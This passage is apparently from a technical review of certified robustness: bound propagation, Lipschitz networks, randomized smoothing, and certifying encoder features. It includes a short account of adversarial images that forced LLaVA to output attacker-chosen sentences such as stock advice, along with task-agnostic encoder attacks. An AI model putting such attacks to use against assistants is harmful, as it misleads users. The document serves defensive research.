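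$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid.

In the example, h₁ is never negative, so ReLU does nothing to it. For h₂, the upper line is 0.5h₂ + 1. Substituting it into the score gives

$$s \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - \big(0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1\big) + b \;=\; 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 1 + b.$$

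The lowest value over the allowed inputs is −1 + b, at (0, 0). That is enough to prove the case b = 1.5, where intervals failed. This method does better because it combines the terms in x₁ and x₂ before looking for the worst input.

The same linear bound works for a Euclidean budget. Its minimum is then its value at x minus ε times the Euclidean norm of its coefficients, instead of minus ε times the sum of their absolute values.

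### Splitting into cases

With b = 0.5, the linear bound is −0.5 and the proof fails again, although the true minimum is 0.5. A verifier can now split the problem by the sign of h₂:

- If h₂ is at least 0, then ReLU(h₂) = h₂ and the score is 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- If h₂ is negative, then ReLU(h₂) = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so the answer is certified. Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier picks a neuron whose sign the attacker can change, splits on that sign, computes bounds for both halves, and keeps splitting any half that remains unproved. The method is complete, meaning that given unlimited time it ends with either a proof or an adversarial example.

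The number of cases is the main difficulty, because 30 undecided neurons can produce more than a billion. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

Current verifiers tighten each bound so that they need fewer splits. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent and includes the condition from each split (such as "h₂ is negative") in the next bound. It also adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. For some smaller networks, it uses a mixed-integer optimizer.

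### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organizers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

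| Task | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Residual network on Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. Some of the proofs for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, cover an attacker who can change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons with a fixed sign. The transformers have only two or three layers and a perturbation budget of 1/255, but their products and exponentials are harder to enclose between lines than ReLU is.

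The results on CIFAR-100 show how much the splitting matters. The α,β-CROWN team designed this test and left out the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then CROWN with tuned slopes, verified none of the 200 images in the test, while α,β-CROWN verified 127.

In the transformer test, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other entry managed more than 123. This result needs caution because the test's designers had removed most of the images for which an attack succeeded. A faulty proof would therefore probably have gone unnoticed, and the designers warn that the test may not reveal such faults. The judges also penalized ACT for ten answers on other tests.

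Verifiers can have bugs. The judges penalized NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, for 94 answers, and α,β-CROWN for one. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples, which, unlike false proofs, do not endanger anyone who relies on a proof. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers, so an answer very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the long term, verifiers should output proofs that a separate program can check.

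### Training networks to be provable

Verification works much better on networks trained for it. In certified training, the loss includes the worst score that the interval bounds allow, so the network learns weights for which those bounds are tight. The competition included six such networks, trained with a blend of this loss and the loss under attack. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the test, ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

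| Data and maximum-norm budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The first two rows show that certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but nobody knows which network is more robust. If every unresolved image turned out to be safe, the standard network would reach 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%. At 8/255, few images are unresolved, so a better verifier would hardly raise certified accuracy. Training has already reduced clean accuracy substantially there.

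### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

As shown earlier, a Lipschitz constant L for the scores gives a certified Euclidean radius equal to the margin divided by √2·L. Computing the margin takes one run of the network, but finding a good value for L is difficult.

Suppose a network applies layer f₁ and then f₂, with constants L₁ and L₂. Then

$$\lVert f_2(f_1(x+\delta)) - f_2(f_1(x)) \rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert f_1(x+\delta) - f_1(x) \rVert \;\le\; L_2 L_1 \lVert\delta\rVert.$$

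Repeating the step for K layers gives

$$L \;\le\; L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The layer's bias doesn't affect this constant because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The product of the layer norms grows quickly. Twenty layers, each with a norm of 1.5, give 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. Even a margin of 10 yields a certified radius of only 10 / (1.414 × 3,325), or about 0.002, which is roughly half a brightness level in a single pixel.

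The true constant can be far smaller than the product of the layers' norms. For example, if one layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a norm of 2 and the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the next layer's. The ReLUs between the layers usually reduce the stretch further. L also has to hold for every input, including ones that look nothing like the image under test.

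A better estimate of L would not help an ordinary network much, because the real distance to the decision boundary is often tiny. Brau and colleagues moved one CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary of a standard 56-layer network, and the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

### Networks with a constant of 1

The alternative is to design every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that their product is also at most 1. The ideal weight matrix is orthogonal, which means it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A chain of such matrices has a norm of exactly 1, so multiplying their individual norms does not overestimate the norm of the chain.

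There are three ways to train orthogonal matrices. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which pushes the matrix toward orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. The second computes the matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is a rotation for any square matrix θ; in two dimensions, the off-diagonal entries of θ determine the angle. The third starts with an orthogonal matrix and keeps it orthogonal at every training update.

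ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it works poorly in such a network because it maps all negative numbers to zero, which erases differences needed for a large margin. Designers therefore prefer functions that preserve differences better, such as sorting activations in small groups or taking the absolute value.

With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a small margin is also easy to certify but useless. The usual remedy is a loss that penalizes any margin below √2·ε, which is about 0.2 for the standard test radius of ε = 36/255 (≈ 0.14).

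Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieved the strongest results so far in *LipNeXt*. They replaced convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some features one position left, right, up or down, and used orthogonal matrices to mix the features. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length exactly. They could train networks with up to 2 billion parameters because they updated the orthogonal matrices directly and approximated the compute-intensive matrix exponential with a few multiplications.

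The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the leading network of this kind from 2025. Both networks used additional synthetic training images for the CIFAR results, but only BRONet used them for ImageNet.

| Data and Euclidean radius | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% |
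| ImageNet, clean | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of about 3 points on ImageNet, but their baseline is a BRONet trained without synthetic images. LipNeXt leads the better BRONet by half a point and is more than 20 times as large. At a radius of 1, a separate LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet and labels 41.0% of clean images correctly. Scale does seem to help LipNeXt. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

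The largest gap in this approach is attention, the core operation of transformers and therefore of today's language models. Attention multiplies the input by quantities that also depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast and it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

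Underestimating L is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the certified radius is then too large. The power method, a common algorithm for estimating the spectral norm, approaches the norm from below. If an evaluator stops it too early and estimates a norm of 1 for each of 20 layers whose true norm is 1.1, the reported radius is 1.1²⁰, or nearly 7, times too large. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which exploitable flaws in a widely used certifier let it declare a digit classifier robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of test images, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

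### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing requires nothing from the network except that someone can run it. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f most often chooses when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value:

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

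Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues derived the first guarantee for this scheme from differential privacy, a theory about protecting individual records in a database. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible radius. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the top class A, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of every other class. If p_A is at least p_B, the smoothed classifier returns A for every change with a Euclidean norm below

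$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If we know only p_A, the other classes can share at most 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The proof is a worst-case argument about the base classifier f. Suppose we know only that f returns A for a share p_A of the noisy copies around x. The attacker moves the input to x + δ, which moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. We then look for the f, among all those consistent with p_A, that returns A least often in the new cloud.

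It would give up A exactly where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For two normal clouds of the same width, that ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not depend on any other direction. The worst f therefore answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else on the other. To give A a share p_A in the old cloud, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move it is closer by ‖δ‖, and the share of A is

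$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This probability exceeds one half, so A still wins the vote, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any actual f gives A at least this probability, so the same guarantee holds.

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could lower A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%.

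A linear classifier is the worst case that the certificate allows for, so its certified radius equals its actual distance to the boundary. Readout B from the two-number example outputs yes when the second input is positive, so at x = (1, 0.2) its boundary is 0.2 away. With σ = 0.5, the second input stays positive under noise with probability Φ(0.4), or about 66%, which gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

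Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz method. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier predicts class A when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. Because this bound comes from the noise, smoothing doesn't need the constraints on the weights that the Lipschitz method uses to keep the constant small.

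### The price of sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates it by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input. The evaluator then calculates a lower confidence bound on p_A, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound. The certificate is correct except with a small probability that the evaluator chooses, often 0.1%.

For the same proportion of votes, more samples give a larger certified radius. If 180 of 200 noisy copies receive label A, the 0.1% lower bound on p_A is about 0.82, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.45. With 90,000 out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius 0.63, close to the 0.64 that p_A = 0.9 would give. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a gap of up to 30 percentage points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and attributes it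 to the conservative bound from 200 samples. However, the attacks were designed for a different model, so part of the gap may reflect weak attacks.

Sampling also limits the radius when every copy agrees. If the true probability were p, all n copies would receive label A with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives the lower bound

$$p_A \ge 0.001^{1/n}.$$

With n = 100,000 samples, the lower confidence bound on the top class's probability can be at most 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. No image can therefore have a certified radius above about 3.81σ, however easy it is to classify. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

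Increasing σ raises the limit but destroys detail in the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers labelled 67% of clean images correctly with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. The base classifier has to classify noisy images accurately, so researchers usually add noise to its training images. Alternatively, they place a denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

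A certificate with 100,000 samples requires running the network 100,000 times per image, whereas a Lipschitz network needs one run. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier's vote, so it gives no guarantee to someone who deploys the faster base classifier instead.

### The maximum norm in high dimension

If an attacker may change each of d input values by up to ε, the total Euclidean change can reach ε√d. A Euclidean radius R therefore guarantees safety only up to R/√d in the maximum norm. Cohen and colleagues proved that no method can certify a larger Euclidean radius from the class probabilities alone, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would switch its answer.

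For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), √d is about 55, so a budget of 8/255 requires R = 1.74, which is large but attainable for some images. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, and even a budget of 4/255 requires R = 6.1. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 1.6 times the full range from black to white, and noise that strong would hide most of the picture.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that changing the noise cannot work in general for the maximum norm, because any noise that protects every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d for almost all pixels. Bound propagation does not have this problem, since the intervals it starts with are exactly a maximum-norm budget.

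### Current figures for smoothing

*Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) collects the certified accuracies of smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 and adds its own method to the comparison. This method trains a small extra network to correct the features that a fixed encoder produces from noisy images.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 42.8% | 23.0% | 9.8% |
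| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 57.2% | 37.6% | 19.4% |
| The same, with a diffusion model to remove noise | 62.8% | 41.2% | 22.0% |
| Extra network on fixed features (Deng and colleagues) | 75.0% | 65.1% | 47.8% |

The last row is an outlier. At radius 1.75, Deng and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 51.8%, while the next best method reaches 27.0%. By the √d conversion, 51.8% would also be a certified accuracy at 8/255 in the maximum norm, well above the 35.49% that verifiers proved for networks trained specifically for that budget. Every row uses the same theorem, so the whole gain would have to come from a base classifier that is much better at recognizing very noisy images. The third row is a safer basis for planning.

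Even so, smoothing leads at larger Euclidean radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at radius 1, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4% in 2026. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier in the third row also leads at moderate radii. It certifies 62.8% at 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42). LipNeXt probably leads at 36/255 (0.14), where it certifies 81.7%, since the smoothed classifier falls from 82.8% on clean images to 72.0% at 0.25. LipNeXt's guarantee also has no sampling error and takes a single run.

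*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher numbers on CIFAR-10, such as 81.0% at radius 3, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method. That radius limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the guarantee is weaker than one for the same Euclidean radius. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. Unless the error of that approximation is bounded, the method only estimates the radius and doesn't prove it.

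### What an output certificate leaves out

All these certificates describe one complete network. Replacing the readout changes every margin, so certification has to start again even if the encoder stays the same. The same methods can be applied to the encoder alone, since a verifier can stop at the features and smoothing can average features instead of counting votes. The resulting bound limits how far the features can move but does not guarantee that the output will not change.

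A certificate also depends on the set of labels. A proof that a picture keeps the label "dog" still holds for coarser labels, such as "animal" for both dogs and cats. It does not cover finer labels, because a much smaller change to the picture may switch its label from "terrier" to "spaniel", and ruling that out requires a new certificate.

A guarantee in one norm can be converted to another, but it becomes much weaker. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees only 2.3/255 in the maximum norm, and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.03. Changes that people would consider small can also be large in both norms. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel alters almost every value in it. Verifiers can handle some such changes if they are given a description of the resulting set of images, but the provable range may be tiny. One VNN-COMP test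 moves a camera through a room, and its proofs cover movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Finally, a certified answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, which researchers can identify because test images have labels, but the images a model classifies in use have no labels. LipNeXt mislabels 43% of clean ImageNet photographs, and any of these errors with a large enough margin also receives a valid certificate.

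## Deciding whether to certify the output or the features

Since every new readout needs a new output certificate, a company that supplies encoders may prefer to guarantee the features instead.

### The case for a feature guarantee

The most common argument for certifying features is that if ten tasks share an encoder, one bound on its features could replace ten output certificates. With randomized smoothing, this may save less computation than it seems to, because much of the work is running the encoder on noisy copies of the input, and all ten readouts can use the same noisy features. If each certificate fails with a probability of at most 0.1%, all ten hold together with a probability of at least 99%. Reusing a feature bound matters more when the readout also takes a lot of computation, as a language model does.

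If the readout doesn't exist yet, nobody can compute its margin, so a provider who wants to offer a guarantee in advance has to offer one about the features. A private readout is a weaker reason to certify the features, because its owner can certify the output without showing the readout to anyone. Smoothing only requires running the whole system, although 100,000 queries per image to a paid encoder may cost too much.

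Captions and other free text have no fixed set of labels, so it is unclear what counts as the same answer. "A dog on a beach" and "a beach with a dog" are different strings with the same content. Xia and colleagues point out that smoothing methods for generated text first reduce it to a label, such as harmful or harmless. That works if harm is the only concern, but a caption can become wrong without becoming harmful. A feature bound avoids the choice of labels, but it doesn't by itself limit how much the caption can change, because a small change in the features may cause a large change in the language model's output.

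### Attacks that need only the encoder

The remaining argument is about security. Many products use the same few public encoders, and an attacker can download them too. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, ran PGD on the features alone, without using any label or readout. Their attack looks for

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(g(x+\delta)-\mu,\; g(x)-\mu\big),$$

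where μ is the average feature vector over a sample of images. Subtracting μ is necessary because the features of some encoders are not centred on zero, which makes raw cosine similarities hard to interpret. The budget was 8/255, and the typical change was about 2.5 brightness levels per pixel.

The table shows results for a small version of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. Segmentation means outlining the objects in a picture, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

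| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Features of the image patches | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Classification readout | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Segmentation readout | 40.6% | 9.2% |

Knowing the readout gave the attacker almost no advantage. The same method cut the score for retrieving pictures of the same building from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easiest test. It also cut the CIDEr score of PaliGemma, a captioning model, from 131.4 to 16.4, even though the attack did not use PaliGemma's language model. CIDEr measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes a single attack on the encoder's internal structure that also disrupted captioning, retrieval and depth estimation.

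An attack made for one product can also work on another that shares its encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have different language models, but both use CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million image–text pairs to give matching pictures and texts similar features. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA on adversarial images they had made for OpenFlamingo, and LLaVA's caption score fell from about 115 to 25.5.

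These attacks depend on the customer keeping the encoder largely unchanged. When Pulfer and colleagues retrained all the weights of three encoders for a new task, accuracy on images made to attack the original versions was 84.5% to 92.4%. When they instead used LoRA, which trains only small additions to frozen weights, accuracy under attack was 10.4% to 15.6%. A certificate for the original encoder covers neither modified version, so a customer who adapts an encoder lightly can lose the certificate and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

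### The case against

Users care about the network's answer, so a proof that small perturbations of a scan won't change its diagnosis is useful by itself. A proof that the scan's features move by at most 0.3 implies nothing about the diagnosis until someone specifies the readout. The value 0.3 is also arbitrary, because multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing the readout's weights by 10 changes the bound to 3 but leaves all the scores the same.

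A feature guarantee can also be stricter than necessary. It restricts movement in every direction, including directions that no readout uses, and training an encoder to meet it may reduce accuracy for no benefit. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) call feature robustness a stronger requirement than classification robustness in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, because an intermediate state of the model must be stable as well as the output. This is true only if the readout has enough margin. In the two-number example, readout B flipped after its features moved by just 0.03.

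### Impersonation and measures without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested whether an attacker could fool a classifier without access to it. They took pairs of cat and dog photographs that a linear readout classified correctly. Using only the encoder, they altered each cat photograph until its features resembled those of the paired dog photograph, and vice versa. Their "impersonation attack" uses PGD to reduce the distance between the altered image's features and the target's, instead of raising the training loss.

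After 50 steps, the attack fooled the readout in 76% to 91% of cases for each of nine ordinary encoders. However, the budget was generous, since the changes in the example images could be as large as 0.10 in the maximum norm, or about 25 brightness levels, compared with the usual 8.

They also proposed ways to measure an encoder's robustness without labels, so that the result doesn't depend on a task. Let d be a distance between feature vectors, let x, x′ and x″ be random images, and let x̂ be the version of x, within the budget, whose features move furthest. The quantile of the feature displacement is

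$$q = P\big[d(g(x'),g(x'')) \le d(g(\hat x),g(x))\big].$$

A q of 99.9% means that the attack moved the features further than the distance between 99.9% of pairs of unrelated images. Rescaling the features doesn't change q, so it isn't arbitrary in the way a bare number such as 0.3 is.

Breakaway risk is the probability that an attacked image ends up closer to a random other image than to its own original:

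$$P\big[d(g(\hat x),g(x')) < d(g(\hat x),g(x))\big].$$

For overlap risk, the attacker moves two images towards each other. Let a(x, x′) be the version of x, within the budget, whose features come closest to those of x′. The risk is

$$P\big[d(g(x),g(a(x',x))) < d(g(x),g(a(x,x')))\big].$$

Suppose each image's feature is a single number, 0 for x and 10 for x′, and an attacker can shift each feature by up to 6. Moving x to 6 puts it 4 from x′ and 6 from its original value, so it is now closer to x′ than to where it started. If the attacker also moves x′ to 4, the altered x′ is closer to the original x than the altered x is, so the ranges that the two features can reach overlap.

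Finding the worst perturbations exactly is impractical, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated all three measures with PGD on 1,000 images or pairs of images, limiting perturbations to 0.05. They compared encoders of several designs and hardened two, MOCOv2 (a convolutional network) and MOCOv3 (a transformer), by training them for ten more rounds on adversarial examples, again without labels. The hardened versions in the table were trained on attacks against the encoder's own training loss.

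| Measure | MOCOv2 | MOCOv2, hardened | MOCOv3 | MOCOv3, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median quantile, 10 steps | 99.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| Median quantile, 50 steps | 99.9% | 3.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.000% | 0.230% | 0.285% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| Impersonation success, 50 steps | 76.4% | 71.9% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Clean accuracy, linear readout | 67.4% | 57.2% | 68.6% | 65.3% |

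Even a breakaway risk of 0.254% means that, in a collection of 100,000 images, about 254 are closer to the attacked image than its original is. The original was the nearest neighbour for 64.4% of attacked images with the hardened version of MOCOv2, and for none with the ordinary version.

The measures can also rank encoders differently. Among the ordinary convolutional encoders, AMDIM had the highest breakaway risk (0.414%) but the lowest overlap risk (34.3%).

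Better feature measures did little to stop impersonation. Hardening MOCOv2 cut its overlap risk from 91.8% to zero, yet after 50 steps the attack succeeded almost as often as before hardening. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the altered images were more visibly distorted, which a person might spot. Hardened MOCOv3 had a much lower overlap risk than the ordinary version but was easier to impersonate. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that its training may have been too gentle.

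Weak attacks explain part of the mismatch. The overlap estimate used an attack with 10 steps of 0.001, so no pixel could move more than 0.01, a fifth of the budget, from its random starting point. The median quantile for hardened MOCOv3 was 0.5% after 10 steps and 99.9% after 50, which shows how misleading a 10-step attack can be.

### Hardening one encoder for many tasks

An encoder that resists attacks can still help several tasks at once. The strongest early evidence comes from FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. It starts from the original CLIP encoder g₀ and trains a copy g to minimize

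$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \lVert g(x+\delta) - g_0(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The original features are a fixed target. Since δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes, the loss also keeps the features of clean images near their old values, so existing readouts still work without retraining. If the true maximum at an image were ρ², the clean and attacked features would both lie within ρ of g₀(x), and so within 2ρ of each other. Training uses only ten steps of PGD, so it doesn't establish such a bound.

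An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to classify adversarial ImageNet pictures correctly by comparing their features with those of the class names. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with it. TeCoA trains only on ImageNet's class names, so features can shift badly relative to other words. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector, while language models such as LLaVA's receive the vector with its length intact. FARE avoids both problems and needs no labels. Its training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

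The table gives clean scores followed by scores under attack at 4/255, the budget used to train both hardened encoders. The first four rows are for LLaVA with each encoder, and the last two are for CLIP as a classifier.

| Task | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO (CIDEr) | 115.5 / 3.1 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 102.4 / 40.9 |
| Captions, Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 77.5 / 1.0 | 48.6 / 19.5 | 61.6 / 22.8 |
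| Questions about pictures, VQAv2 | 74.5% / 0.0% | 63.2% / 31.7% | 68.3% / 30.5% |
| Questions about text in pictures | 37.1% / 0.0% | 20.7% / 9.3% | 27.6% / 10.9% |
| Classification, average of 13 other datasets | 73.1% / 0.0% | 54.2% / 31.9% | 61.1% / 32.4% |
| Classification, ImageNet | 74.9% / 0.0% | 75.2% / 44.3% | 70.4% / 33.3% |

FARE improved robustness on every task. It beats TeCoA mainly on clean images, and their scores under attack are often close. TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, where it was trained with the labels, which is a reason to optimize for the output when the task is known in advance.

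Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each sentence. They succeeded all 150 times with the original CLIP, even at 2/255, but never with FARE at 4/255.

None of these results is a certificate. When Malik and colleagues retested FARE at 8/255, attackers could again usually make the model produce the sentence they wanted. With FARE, the hardened encoder mentioned earlier, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 25.9% to 14.2% under a stronger attack.

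### Later versions of the idea

Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust an encoder can become. They trained LLaVA with an encoder that had no such constraint, and its average caption score was 96.1 on clean pictures and 41.6 under the stronger attack. FARE, which has the constraint, scored 87.6 and 13.0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the unconstrained encoder was also adversarially trained at a much larger scale. A smaller unconstrained encoder, adversarially trained only on ImageNet, scored 7.3 under the same attack, lower than FARE. Without the constraint, the developer must also retrain the language model to use the new features, as *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) and *Double Visual Defense* (2025) do.

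Other successors keep the encoder as a plug-in replacement or work on CLIP itself:

- *LORE* (2025) treats performance on clean images as a constraint instead of relying on a hand-tuned balance, and reports better results than FARE, especially under stronger attacks.
- *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the approach to CLIP's text encoder, which FARE leaves unprotected.
- *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) use richer descriptions than class names to guide the training.
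- *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on adversarial web images with their original captions. For a smaller CLIP model, average accuracy over 14 datasets was 56.1% on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255, a much smaller budget than in the FARE table.

In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) combine TeCoA and FARE. They train one copy of the encoder with each loss and add a term that keeps the two copies' outputs on clean images similar. The final encoder is a running average of both sets of weights. They report that this encoder outperforms either copy trained alone, which suggests that matching answers and stabilizing features are complementary.

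Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, aim for a defence that needs adversarial tuning only once and then protects many tasks. Their system, ZePAD, combines two adversarially tuned public encoders with a third trained on clean local data. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the more confident ones get more weight. If a classifier gives its top class probability m, its weight is proportional to

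$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)},$$

so a classifier that is 90% confident counts about six times as much as one that is 50% confident.

Eleven small encoders were tested before and after adversarial tuning on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy over five other datasets rose after tuning from 76.0% to 80.5% on clean images, and from 33.9% to 62.6% under an attack that had a budget of 10/255 and used no knowledge of the task.

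Much of ZePAD's gain seems to come from using encoders that the attacker didn't target. In one test, accuracy under attack was 35.5% for the original encoder, 59.4% for the three-encoder system without adversarial tuning, and 74.7% for the full system. An attack on all three encoders and the weighting rule would be a harder test. ZePAD also combines class predictions, so it doesn't supply robust features that a language model could use.

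### Which guarantee to choose

| Situation | Suitable guarantee |
|---|---|
| A team runs one classifier with fixed labels | An output certificate, since it covers the answer directly and ignores harmless feature movements |
| Several finished classifiers share a frozen encoder | Output certificates computed from the same noisy features, or a feature bound if sampling is too slow |
| A provider supplies an encoder for readouts that others will build | A feature bound, stated with its norm, budget and feature scale; each customer then checks its own readout |
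| An encoder feeds a model that writes free text | An output certificate if the risk comes down to a yes/no question; otherwise a feature bound, which leaves the text itself uncertified |
| Customers will retrain or adapt the encoder | A new certificate after the changes |
| No certificate reaches the budget that matters | No guarantee: harden the encoder, attack the complete system adaptively, and report the result as a measurement |

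## Certifying a feature map by bounding its layers

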